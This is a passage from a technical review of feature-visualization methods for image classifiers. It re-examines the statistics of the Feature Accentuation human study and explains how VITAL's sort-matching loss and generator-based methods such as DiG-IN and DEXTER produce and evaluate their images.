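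The team recruited three separate groups through Prolific. One saw accentuated images, another saw dataset examples, and a control group got no explanation. Participants received one dollar for about five minutes of work, which is roughly six seconds per question if everyone answered all 50.

The team excluded people whose completion time, or whose accuracy within their group, was more than three standard deviations from the average. This rule can't exclude people who click at random, because they score around 50%, close to the averages of all three groups. Any who remained would have pulled those averages towards 50%, so the explanations may have helped attentive participants more than the averages suggest.

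### One more correct answer in fifty

| Explanation | People | Mean accuracy, with printed standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3 ± 5.05% | 17 |
| Dataset example | 97 | 55.9 ± 5.04% | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 98 | 58.4 ± 4.98% | 22 |

The three groups add up to 293 people, although the paper gives a total of 298. The last column adds up to 53 for 50 units, presumably because of ties.

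People's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher with accentuated images than with dataset examples, or about one more correct answer in 50 questions. The paper reports p = 0.021 for this difference, from a two-sample t-test, but the printed standard errors are far too large for that p-value. If they were the standard errors of the two averages, the difference would have a standard error of √(5.04² + 4.98²), or 7.1 points, and p would be around 0.7.

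The printed errors seem to come from a formula for a single question. When n people answer one question and a share q of them get it right, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). For the accentuation group, this gives

√(0.584 × 0.416 / 98) = 4.98%

The formula reproduces all three printed errors to the second decimal. It also supports the individual group sizes, so the total of 298 is more likely to be the mistake.

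But each average covers 50 questions, or about 4,900 answers per group. If the answers were independent, the error would be about 0.7 points for each group and 1.0 for the difference. A 2.5-point gain would then roughly match the reported p-value, so the test probably compared participants' individual scores. The paper describes the gain as an average "across features" and doesn't specify whether the test used people or units. A two-sample test on the 50 unit averages could have given p = 0.021 only if the units had hardly differed in difficulty, which would be surprising given how much they differed in earlier studies.

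By the same calculation, dataset examples beat no explanation by 5.6 points, more than five times the standard error. Both kinds of image therefore helped people with these questions, but the difference between them is much less certain.

### Would the gain hold for other units?

A test that compares participants shows whether other people would probably get a similar result on the same 50 questions, but not whether accentuation would help with 50 new units. Each unit had only one question, with one target, one dataset example and one pair of choices, so luck in selecting the images could change its result a great deal.

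Judging by the counts in the last column, the benefit seems to have varied widely between units. The control group was best, or tied for best, for 17 of the 50 units. If the explanations had raised accuracy by the same amount for every unit, this would have happened by chance for only about three. So for many units, people did no better with either explanation than with none, and some explanations may have misled them.

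The significance of the 2.5-point gain across units depends on this variation. If the true advantage of accentuation over dataset examples has a standard deviation of 15 points between questions, the average advantage over 50 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points, including chance in people's answers, and p would be around 0.3. The gain would be significant only if the standard deviation were about 5 points or less.

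Hamblin and colleagues also point out that accentuation was the best explanation for more units than dataset examples were (22 to 14, ignoring ties). This adds little evidence, because 36 coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

Testing more units would reduce the standard error more than recruiting more people for the same units. If the same roughly 4,900 answers per group were spread over 350 units, with 14 answers for each, the standard error in the example above would fall from 2.3 to about 1.3 points. When Colin and colleagues compared whole networks in a pilot for their 2026 study, they similarly found that the number of units mattered more for stable estimates than the number of answers per unit.

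### The dataset example had a handicap

The team chose each target to be unlike the dataset example, then chose both answers to be like the target, so the dataset example was unlike everything else in the question. The accentuated image began as a copy of the target and stayed close to it. The two explanations therefore differed both in whether they were synthetic and in how close they were to the target, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

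Hamblin and colleagues say they made this choice because they designed accentuation to explain activations that are atypical or hard to understand, and they wanted to test it on that use. A dataset example might fail to explain such an activation because it may excite the unit for a different reason from the target. The case is worth studying, since people often want to understand a network's response precisely when it surprises them. But the result doesn't cover more typical targets, for which the dataset example would be a closer match and might well do better than an edited photograph.

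Even for unusual targets, the study omits an obvious natural alternative to accentuated images. Someone who wants to know why a unit responded to a pretzel could look for other photographs that resemble the pretzel and also excite the unit. The team selected the correct choice by almost the same criteria, so it could have used the runner-up from that search as a nearby natural exemplar. If people had done as well with the runner-up as with the accentuated image, the advantage would come from closeness to the target, and optimization would be unnecessary.

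The unedited target would also be a useful comparison, but it is unclear from the written description whether the control group saw it. If it did, the group's 50.3% means that the photograph alone didn't help, and most of the accentuated image's benefit must come from the edit. Otherwise, some of the benefit could come from seeing the target, which the accentuated image largely preserves.

Participants also saw only one dataset example, although people in the 2020 experiments had done much better with a full display of photographs. Several examples would have been more likely to include something like the target. A photograph that resembles the target but doesn't activate the unit might be especially helpful, because it shows what the unit doesn't respond to. Hamblin and colleagues had such photographs but used them only as incorrect choices.

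In practice, someone examining a puzzling photograph can look at a whole set of exemplars first, so the more relevant question is how much an accentuated image adds to them. The paper recommends using accentuation together with heatmaps and other tools, but the experiment did not test it in combination with anything else.

All 50 units also came from one layer of one old network. The results might differ for early layers or for vision transformers.

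### No replication, and one close relative

The *Feature Accentuation* preprint has two versions, from February and June 2024, and its public record lists no journal publication. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version of the paper and no replication of its human experiment. The later neuroscience studies, such as the monkey experiment by Prince and colleagues, didn't test whether people who see accentuated images can predict a unit's response.

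Other human studies up to late 2026 also lack the direct comparison. Görgün and colleagues used natural crops as a standard for rating synthetic images, and Colin and colleagues always showed both kinds together. Chiaburu and colleagues explained their two units with photographs only. Even with so few units, their survey took participants 25 minutes on average, which may help explain why large human comparisons are rare.

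The closest later experiment replaced people with an AI model. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edited photographs to explain sparse-autoencoder units in two vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into small square patches and compute a list of activations h for each one. To change a unit's strength in a patch, the method computes

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

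where z is the unit's current activation in that patch and w is its direction in the list. At γ = 0 the unit's contribution disappears, at γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 4 the contribution is four times as strong. The method edits only the patches where the unit is most active. A separate network, trained to turn patch activations back into pictures, then produces one image with the unit weakened and another with it strengthened.

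In one example, the photographs that activated a unit most and least suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but they didn't show whether the bird's pose or being in flight also mattered. Strengthening the unit's activation turned the tail bright white, which suggested that the unit responded to the colour.

The test resembled the one in *Feature Accentuation*. Gu and colleagues paired photographs that were very similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated a unit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra then had to choose the more strongly activating one after seeing different sets of reference images. The researchers used four photograph collections, two of birds, one of cars and ImageNet. With two networks, this made eight settings, each with 1,000 units and five pairs per unit. Averaged over the eight settings, the reported scores are:

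| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.8% |
| The same, plus edited versions | 67.5% |
| The same, plus weakly activating photographs | 71.7% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Weakly activating photographs added about five points to accuracy, and edited images added about one, whether or not the weakly activating photographs were included. The gain from edited images appeared in seven of the eight settings, so it is probably real for this judge. In the eighth, ImageNet with the DINOv3 network, adding edited images to the strongly activating photographs alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

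This design improves on the accentuation experiment by covering far more units and by adding the synthetic images to natural ones instead of comparing them with a single, deliberately distant exemplar. The results suggest that a researcher who wants to improve a display of photographs should first add photographs that don't activate the unit, which are easier to obtain than synthetic images and helped much more. But a language model may use pictures differently from a person. It might compare fine details across many images without tiring, or miss a change that a person would see at once.

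The team also fed the edited images back into the network, and the unit's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of the images may therefore have shown the judge a change unrelated to the unit. Accentuation has less of this problem because it directly optimizes the unit's response to the picture. Its small advantage in the human test doesn't necessarily apply to other ways of editing photographs, and the small gain that Gu and colleagues found doesn't settle how useful accentuated images would be next to a full set of exemplars.

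## VITAL: matching the internal statistics of real images

VITAL starts from noise and steers the image towards a set of photographs, usually 50, whereas feature accentuation keeps the image close to a single photograph. Görgün and colleagues presented VITAL in October 2025 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. The optimizer changes the image until the activations in the network's intermediate layers have much the same distribution as they do for the photographs, instead of raising the unit's activation.

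The main aim was to prevent repetition. For example, a channel that detects eyes responds strongly at a few positions in a photograph of a dog and weakly everywhere else. Activation maximization rewards every additional eye, so the image can fill up with them. VITAL penalizes the extra eyes but still allows repetition where photographs show it, as in a honeycomb.

### How VITAL makes an image

For a category output, the procedure is:

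1. Choose 50 training photographs of the category at random.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations in several layers.
3. Run a noise image through the same network.
4. For every channel in those layers, measure how much the image's activations differ from those of the photographs.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the total difference, and repeat from step 3.

The computer minimizes

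L(x) = Σ over layers of L_SM + α₁ · TV(x) + α₂ · ‖x‖

where L_SM is the sort-matching loss explained below, TV(x) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, and ‖x‖ measures the overall size of the pixel values. The last two terms have small weights and only reduce noise. The computer also shifts the image slightly at each step. As in MACO, a transparency map hides areas that mattered little during the optimization.

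VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate an image for a category output, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. Görgün and colleagues matched one block of layers at a time in ResNet50 and found that the early layers supplied colours and textures, while the later ones added shapes but also more noise. They therefore matched five blocks together. Equal weights on all five gave good category images in ResNet50, but other networks needed different weights. The last block's weight was a hundred times that of the others in DenseNet121 and a tenth of it in one of the vision transformers.

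When VITAL visualizes a category output, its loss has no term for that output. The category affects the picture only through the choice of photographs, so the same procedure could make a picture for any set of similar photographs, even if the network has no output for them.

### Sort matching on four numbers

Yabin Zhang and colleagues proposed sort matching for style transfer in 2022. In an invented example with one channel, four positions and two reference photographs, the channel's activations are 0, 6, 2, 0 for one photograph and 2, 0, 8, 2 for the other. Sorting the lists gives 0, 0, 2, 6 and 0, 2, 2, 8, and averaging them place by place gives the target list 0, 1, 2, 7.

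Suppose the synthetic image currently produces the activations 5, 1, 6, 4. Its lowest value should become the lowest target, its second-lowest value the second-lowest target, and so on:

| Position | Activation | Rank | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | second-highest | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | lowest | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | highest | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | second-lowest | 1 | 3 |

The loss is the average of the squared differences:

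L_SM = (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5

To reduce it, the optimizer weakens the pattern at positions 1 and 4 and slightly strengthens it at position 3. The image began with three strong copies of the pattern and moves towards having one. Activation maximization would have strengthened all of them. After each step, the computer sorts the new activations, so a different position can become the strongest.

A simpler approach is to match only each channel's mean and variance. DeepInversion, which Hongxu Yin and colleagues published in 2020, does this while also raising the category's output. It uses the means and variances that many convolutional networks store during training for batch normalization. It works only for category outputs, and only on networks with batch normalization, which vision transformers lack. Görgün and colleagues object that two numbers oversimplify the distributions they observed,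 which often didn't follow a bell curve. In the example, the activations −0.2, −0.2, 5.2 and 5.2 have almost the same mean and variance as the target list, but they would represent two equally strong copies of the pattern instead of one.

Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so an image can match the photographs perfectly with its parts in the wrong places. Sort matching also treats each channel separately, so unlike the Gram matrix in the diversity penalty of Olah and colleagues, it does not record which channels respond at the same positions. Channels in deep layers respond to larger arrangements, such as a whole face, which limits how badly parts are misplaced but does not prevent it. The published failures fit this explanation. The generated images of a Persian cat and a husky show implausible anatomy, which the paper attributes to the matching loss, and complex objects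 such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner are hard to make out.

Averaging can also produce a target that matches none of the photographs. If half of them give 0, 0, 8, 8 for some channel and the other half give 0, 0, 0, 0, the target is 0, 0, 4, 4. A category with several facets could therefore produce an image that mixes them, the problem Nguyen and colleagues described in 2016.

### Choosing and clustering the photographs

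Random photographs were unsuitable for a unit inside the network, so the team cut ImageNet's training photographs into patches 64 pixels wide, enlarged them and ran them through the network. It kept the 50 patches with the highest average activation, taking at most one from each photograph. These patches are natural exemplars in the usual sense, so VITAL starts from the kind of image that earlier studies showed participants as the alternative to feature visualization.

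Görgün and colleagues also made separate images for different facets of a category. For three ImageNet categories, they sorted all the training photographs into ten clusters and made one image per cluster from the 50 photographs nearest its centre. On a map of the network's activations, these images were spread across the category instead of gathered in one place.

They used the same idea for single channels that respond to unrelated things. In ResNet50, one channel responds to burritos and to dogs' bodies, and another to mattresses and racing cars. They clustered 1,000 patches for such a channel and made an image for each cluster, which gave separate pictures of the unrelated things.

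Nguyen and colleagues used cluster averages only as starting images, and the search often moved away from them, so that a stuffed pepper turned into a whole one. VITAL keeps the photographs in the loss until the end, which should prevent this. But the image would then probably still show the stuffing even if it had no effect on the "bell pepper" output. VITAL's set of images is more complete, but it mostly repeats what sorting the photographs had already shown.

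### Relevance weighting

Matching all activations can add irrelevant features to visualizations of units inside the network. If most of the patches that excite a beak detector also show grass, the grass activates other channels in the earlier layers, and an image that matches those channels will contain grass. Activation maximization, by contrast, neither rewards nor penalizes features that don't affect the unit's response.

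The remedy is to multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching:

match A(x) ⊙ R(x) instead of A(x)

Here A(x) holds the activations in a layer, and R(x) holds a score for each channel and position that estimates how much the activation there contributed to the unit being explained. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that starts at the unit and works backwards, dividing the unit's response among the activations that fed into it.

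Görgün and colleagues illustrate this with a unit in ResNet50 that detects an animal's ear. One channel in the preceding block responds strongly to the ears in a photograph, and another responds strongly to the background. LRP assigns relevance to the ear channel but not to the background channel. The weighting largely removes the background features that otherwise appear in VITAL's image.

As a made-up example, suppose the ear channel has an activation of 6 and a relevance of 0.5, while the background channel has an activation of 8 and a relevance of 0. Ordinary matching would aim for 6 and 8, emphasizing the background more. Weighted matching would aim for 3 and 0. A background with no relevance to the unit adds nothing to the loss, so optimization does little to create one or to remove one that appears. Such areas mostly stay as noise, which the transparency map then hides.

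Of the newer methods, this is the most direct attempt to satisfy the old causal argument for synthetic images while still modeling the images on photographs. But the result can be no better than the attribution. *VITAL* also tried Guided Backpropagation, another attribution method, and compared the pictures by eye. It did not report a test with randomized network weights like the one in *Feature Accentuation*.

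Görgün and colleagues usually left out the weighting for category outputs. In their example for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the weighted image shows little more than the cap and the colour associated with its spores, while the unweighted one shows a whole mushroom with a stem. They acknowledge a trade-off between a picture people understand easily and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. If LRP is accurate for the mushroom, the images in their main benchmark contain parts that matter little to the output.

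### Scores on ResNet50

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table gives three kinds of score for ResNet50. Accuracy is how often ResNet50 assigns an image to the intended category. FID compares the images with photographs. The CLIP score is how often CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image fits a text, picks the right name from the 1,000 categories.

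| Images | Accuracy | FID (lower is better) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion, 64 images at a time | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| DeepInversion, one at a time | 100% | 123.8 | 4.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

The photographs in the last row are ones that ResNet50 had classified correctly.

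VITAL's accuracy follows almost automatically from its method. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions, and each category's logit is a weighted sum of these averages. In the example above, the target list's average, 2.5, is the mean of the two photographs' averages, 2 and 3. An image that matched its targets in every channel would therefore get exactly the average logits of its reference photographs. If those photographs show tigers, "tiger" will almost certainly have the highest logit.

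The detailed predictions agree with this. ResNet50 gives real tigers a probability of 86.3% for "tiger" and 13.6% for "tiger cat", and it gives VITAL's tiger 86.1% and 13.8%. It gives DeepInversion's tiger 99.8% for "tiger" because DeepInversion raises the category's output directly.

MACO and the Fourier method also maximize the output, so their low accuracy surprised the team. The network classified MACO's Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" ranked second. One reason may be that both methods optimize enlarged crops, while the network was presumably tested on whole images. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how easily people can read an image. The team found MACO's 1,024-pixel-wide images easier for people to read than the 224-pixel ones in the table, yet the network classified only 2.1% of the larger images correctly.

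FID favours VITAL for a similar reason. Here the score uses the averages from ResNet50's last block instead of a separate network, so it measures nearly the same thing that VITAL optimizes. The team acknowledges that the measure is aligned with its method. A less circular test used ResNet50's features to score images made for ConvNeXt, another convolutional network. VITAL's FID was 88.6 and MACO's was 369.6, so VITAL's images were also closer to photographs when measured with a network that the optimizer never used.

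The CLIP score is the best evidence in the benchmark, because CLIP wasn't used to make the images. On the other four networks, VITAL scored between 56% and 68%, while MACO never scored above 18%. Two of these networks are vision transformers. VITAL's own accuracy was lowest on one of them, at 89.6%, and its images for "scorpion" and "water snake" on that network don't clearly show the animals.

However, for the other vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's images more often than photographs (68.2% against 64.8%). Images evidently score higher for being typical, much as the "super-natural" accentuated images did on correlation. A picture that combines the usual features of 50 scorpions might be easier to name than many real photographs of a scorpion, without showing any more accurately what the unit detects.

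### Adding the wrong photographs

Görgün and colleagues corrupted the reference set by adding 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the category, then made the ResNet50 images again. This helps to separate the network's contribution to the images from that of the photographs.

| Outside photographs | Accuracy | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 72.7 | 61.0% |
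| 10 | 99.8% | 86.7 | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 113.3 | 47.3% |

Accuracy barely changed, but CLIP's recognition fell by 19 points. Accuracy does not reflect the worsening picture because the category's average logit stays the highest as long as most of the photographs show that category. The network and the output were the same throughout, so the choice of photographs caused the entire drop in recognition.

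VITAL does tolerate such errors well, as the team emphasizes. CLIP recognized images made with even the worst set more often than those of any other method in the comparison. But the experiment also shows how much a VITAL image depends on its references. In a preliminary test with random photographs unrelated to the unit, the images lost all coherence. A viewer cannot tell from the finished image whether an object in it comes from what the unit responds to or from an unlucky choice of references.

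The number of reference photographs also affected the results. With five per category, FID was 40.3 and CLIP recognized 57.6% of the generated images. With 50, FID rose to 58.8 and recognition to 66.6%, and using 100 made little further difference. More photographs thus made the objects easier to recognize but moved the statistics of the generated images further from those of real ones, probably because averaging removes the variation between photographs. Photographs from outside the training set worked nearly as well as training photographs, with 61.6% recognition, so VITAL doesn't depend on images the network has seen before.

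### Inner units and the strength of the comparison

Category names can't be used to score visualizations of most units inside a network. For 90 such units, Görgün and colleagues compared responses to synthetic images with responses to the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set. The AUC was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO.

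We would expect a value near 0.5 from a method that imitates strongly activating photographs. Measuring it is still a useful check, because VITAL doesn't maximize the unit's activation, so its images might not have activated the unit strongly.

The other two values are strange because activation maximization is meant to produce high activations, yet its images usually activated the units less than the photographs did. The enlarged crops may again be responsible, or the settings may have been poorly suited to ResNet50. In either case, VITAL may have been compared with weaker versions of the older methods than a careful user could produce. The activation check that Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023 would have revealed such a weakness.

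### Ratings and names from 58 people

The larger of the two user studies had 58 volunteers, who filled in an online form with three parts. Görgün and colleagues designed the parts so that each gave participants less information than the one before:

- **Matching a name:** participants saw a category name and rated how well synthetic images showed it, from 1 to 5. There were ten categories.
- **Matching photographs:** participants saw photograph crops that strongly activate a unit inside the network and rated how well images by MACO and VITAL matched them, again from 1 to 5. There were ten units.
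- **Naming:** participants saw nine images without any labels and described each in a word or short phrase. A language model then measured how close each description was to the true category name.

VITAL did best in all three parts. According to the paper, it received about ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as the other methods in the two rating tasks. In the naming task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than MACO's or DeepInversion's. For its worst images, at the fifth percentile, similarity was still close to 0.5, compared with around 0.25 for the other methods.

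The ratings of inner units can't show that VITAL explains them better, because the images were judged against natural exemplars. VITAL had made its images by matching exemplars of the same kind, while MACO had never used them. An unaltered exemplar would presumably have received the highest rating. The ratings confirm only that VITAL reproduces the look of its references.

In the first part, the name told participants what to look for, a bias that the team acknowledges. The naming task avoids this bias and is the most convincing of the three. It shows that people can recognize the objects in VITAL's category images much better than in MACO's. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose one of three versions of the form themselves, and each version showed a given category with only one method. But this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

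Recognizing the object in a visualization is different from understanding the unit. A photograph of a hamburger would also have been easy to name, but the study did not ask participants to name photographs or to predict how a unit would respond.

### The occlusion test with 42 people

In the smaller study, Görgün and colleagues did ask participants for predictions. They followed the occlusion tests of Zimmermann and colleagues and of Fel and colleagues, and tested 42 people on four category outputs and nine inner units of ResNet50, all chosen at random. Participants also rated their confidence on a scale up to three.

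| References | Category outputs | Confidence | Inner units | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.24% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | – | – |
| MACO | 92.86% | 2.51 | 88.89% | 2.14 |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 2.45 | 87.30% | 2.05 |

The percentages make it possible to work out the number of answers. The study had three versions of the inner-unit questions, so with nine units and three methods, each person probably saw three units per method. That makes 42 × 3 = 126 answers for each method, and the scores fit this exactly:

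120/126 = 95.24%
112/126 = 88.89%
110/126 = 87.30%

VITAL therefore led MACO by eight correct answers and the Fourier method by ten. If all the answers were independent, an exact test would give p-values of about 0.10 for the lead over MACO and 0.04 for the lead over the Fourier method. The second would no longer be significant after correcting for comparisons between several methods.

The answers were not independent, because each person answered several questions and there were only nine units. If the three versions had equal numbers of participants, 14 people saw each unit with each method. A single MACO image that misled eight of those 14 would account for the whole gap. The result makes VITAL look promising for these nine units, but gives little reason to expect the same lead on another nine units. It can't support the paper's conclusion that the study confirms VITAL's superiority.

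For category outputs, the same arithmetic gives 42 correct answers out of 42 for VITAL and DeepInversion, 39 for MACO and 38 for the Fourier method. The test was too easy to separate VITAL from DeepInversion, even though CLIP recognized VITAL's images more than twice as often.

Such high scores are probably due in large part to the questions, since people in the pilot by Fel and colleagues were right 83% of the time without reference images. The 42-person study did not test people without reference images, so nobody knows how many of the 120 correct answers depended on VITAL's images.

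Confidence was highest with VITAL for both types of unit, but the averages don't show whether the confident answers were also the correct ones.

### What a VITAL image adds to its photographs

Neither study had a condition in which participants saw only natural exemplars as an explanation. The studies used photographs only as input to the method and as the standard for some of the ratings. This omission matters more for VITAL than for MACO, because anyone who can make a VITAL image already has 50 suitable photographs and could show nine of them instead.

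For category outputs, the image seems to add little to the photographs it condenses. Having one picture instead of many may save time, and the image leaves out anything that the matched layers don't register. But those layers include early ones that respond to all kinds of colours and textures, and the loss doesn't account for which of them the output uses.

The case for VITAL is better for inner units with relevance weighting. Görgün and colleagues argue that the weighting keeps out features that merely occur alongside what the unit detects, such as the grass behind a beak. Photographs would still include the grass, so someone who sees it behind every beak can't tell whether it matters. Heatmaps on the photographs, made with the same LRP scores, would also show that the grass is irrelevant, but they show only where something matters. LRP gives each channel its own score, so a weighted image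 could in principle keep the colour of a beak and drop its texture, a distinction that a heatmap can't express.

It is not yet known whether people notice such distinctions. A study could test this by showing one group of participants the 50 patches or a selection of them, a second group the same patches with heatmaps, and a third group the patches, heatmaps and VITAL image. The query images would have to separate properties that occur in the same place, for instance by pairing yellow beaks with grey ones. An ordinary occlusion test would not be enough, because the occluding square covers the colour and the texture at the same time.

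Görgün and colleagues criticize methods that rely on a second, generative network because users can't tell which parts of an image come from the network under study. VITAL needs no second network, but its reference photographs create much the same problem. The photographs are at least easier to inspect than a generator's weights, and a display could include them next to the finished image.

VITAL has not yet become a standard tool. As of October 2026, Görgün and colleagues do not appear to have published a successor or a larger human test. No independent replication of the two user studies is known, though one may exist. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations*, posted two months after the ICCV conference, and the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues both used MACO for their images.

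## Using generative models to make visualizations realistic

MACO, which fixes an image's frequency content, and VITAL, which matches the internal statistics of real images, both work without a second network. Other researchers add a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, and let the optimizer adjust only the generator's input. This limits the result to images the generator can produce, which rules out most fine-grained noise. But the image then depends on both networks, and the researcher wants to explain only one of them.

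### Searching a generator's input code

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained the generator to reverse CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, by rebuilding photographs from the activations they produce in one of its layers. Training rewarded the generator for matching each photograph's pixels, for matching its activations, and for fooling another network trained to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones.

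To visualize a unit, the computer searches for a code whose picture activates it:

ŷ = arg max over y of { f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ }

Here y is the code, G(y) is the picture and f is the unit's response. The penalty λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005, discourages codes with very large numbers. The gradient passes from the unit back through the picture and the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The team also kept each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

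Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments. According to the team, this is because each number in such a code controls only a small area, so nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Codes from a later layer, in which each number depends on the whole photograph, produced single, coherent objects.

The pictures looked more realistic than earlier visualizations, though the method did badly on faces. Quality was also lower when the team visualized GoogLeNet, and lower still for ResNet-50, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's. So if one network's pictures are clearer than another's, that may only mean that the generator suits that network better.

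Nguyen and colleagues make the usual argument that synthetic images show what causes a unit to respond. For example, grass in an optimized image of a lawn mower suggests that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs might add the grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

To test how much the generator determines the visualizations, the team trained three new networks on 2,000 categories each, 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered. The altered categories contained photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for one network, photographs with swapped colour channels for another, and blurred photographs for the third. Visualizations of the altered categories, made with the same generator as before, showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details.

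So optimization can override the generator's bias when a unit has learned to respond most strongly to something unusual. The test doesn't cover features that have no effect on the unit's activation. If grass has no effect, for example, removing it wouldn't increase the activation, so the optimizer can leave it in the image.

The main paper reports no experiment with human participants. The team chose its settings by picking the best-looking images, and considered it impossible to measure rigorously how well people can interpret an image.

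### Guiding a diffusion model step by step

Later methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, which most of the work below uses, also takes a text prompt. It works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

In diffusion guidance, a unit's gradient influences each of these steps. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it for sparse-autoencoder units in DINOv3. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images, they want to draw images with the probability

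q(x) = p(x) · exp(β f(x)) / Z

where β sets the strength of the guidance and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

∇ log q(x) = ∇ log p(x) + β ∇f(x)

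The first term on the right points towards more probable images, and a diffusion model has learned to estimate this direction at each noise level. The second term is the gradient from ordinary activation maximization. A half-finished image is too noisy for the unit to respond to it meaningfully, so diffusion posterior sampling, which the method builds on, first estimates the finished image and computes the unit's gradient from that estimate.

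Zhou and colleagues also argue that this has an advantage over natural exemplars. When exemplars are all the images above an activation threshold, the selection depends on the threshold, and many of the images barely exceed it. They prove that, for the same average activation, their distribution is at least as close to that of natural images as the distribution of selected images is. But the proof assumes that p matches the distribution of natural images perfectly, which a real generator only approximates, whereas photographs are already natural images.

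### DiG-IN: optimizing the noise and the prompt

The titles of DiG-IN and DEXTER both refer to diffusion guidance, but neither method adds the unit's gradient to the individual denoising steps. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, treat the entire process as one long calculation and optimize what goes into it:

arg max over z, C₁…C_T, E₁…E_T of f(D(z₀))

where z is the starting noise, C_t is the encoded prompt at step t, E_t is the encoded empty prompt that Stable Diffusion uses for comparison, z₀ is the finished latent and D is the decoder. The method uses a version of the denoising process without further randomness, so the same inputs always give the same picture. The computer runs all the steps, measures the unit's response, sends the gradient back through every step and adjusts the inputs. Then it runs the whole process again. After a few rounds, the prompts may no longer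 correspond to any words.

To find a good starting point for the search, an AI model called CogAgent first lists the objects in the five training photographs that most activate the unit. Stable Diffusion then generates eight pictures of each object, and the search starts from the prompt whose pictures activate the unit most on average.

For several units in the last layer of a convolutional network, the best prompt was "water", but pictures made from this prompt activated some of these units only weakly. After optimization, the pictures showed different kinds of water and activated their units more than any training photograph did. Each unit responded strongly to its own kind of water and not to the others. Augustin and colleagues measured these responses on the finished pictures, so the results are good evidence that the optimization found something more specific than the prompt.

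### DEXTER: searching for words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for ordinary words instead. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and Stable Diffusion draws the result. An optimizer then uses the classifier's response to the picture to adjust only a list of 768 numbers placed in front of the sentence, which influences the words BERT chooses.

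The gradient becomes very weak on its way back through the classifier, the image generator and the language model. DEXTER therefore records which word has had the best average result so far in each gap, and makes BERT more likely to choose it again. The search takes about ten minutes per category. A language model then captions the pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

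The team tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet categories, using a ResNet50 classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For 15 categories, annotators had earlier judged that the network's five main features all showed incidental context. For the other 15, the main features all showed the object itself. The table gives the share of generated pictures that the classifier assigned to the intended category.

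| Prompt | Context categories | Object categories |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| DEXTER's words | 63% | 88% |

For object categories, DEXTER did barely better than typing in the category's name. The gain came from categories where the classifier relies on the surroundings, which is also where an explanation is most useful. However, results varied widely between categories.

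Carnemolla and colleagues also report that DEXTER's pictures score higher than those of Nguyen and colleagues on an automatic quality measure, 0.94 against 0.74. The measure uses CLIP to compare how closely a picture matches the words "Good photo" and "Bad photo". Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so its pictures may have an advantage on this measure.

### Which network supplied the zebra?

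Suppose a unit's visualization shows a whole zebra. The unit may respond to the whole animal, or it may respond only to black and white stripes, with the generator adding the animal because it rarely saw such stripes on anything else. A viewer can't tell which from the picture alone.

With DiG-IN, the zebra could appear before the unit's gradient has any effect. If the top photographs show zebras, CogAgent outputs "zebra", and Stable Diffusion draws zebras that activate the unit strongly. The search then starts from a zebra, and the objective doesn't favour removing the legs and head if they don't lower the response. With DEXTER, "zebra" may just be the word that produces the most stripes.

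Step-by-step guidance has the same problem, and the formula for q shows how large it can be. Suppose a generator draws zebras nine times as often as striped cloth, and a unit responds to both with a value of 5. Guidance multiplies both probabilities by exp(5β), so nine out of ten of these pictures still show zebras, however strong the guidance is.

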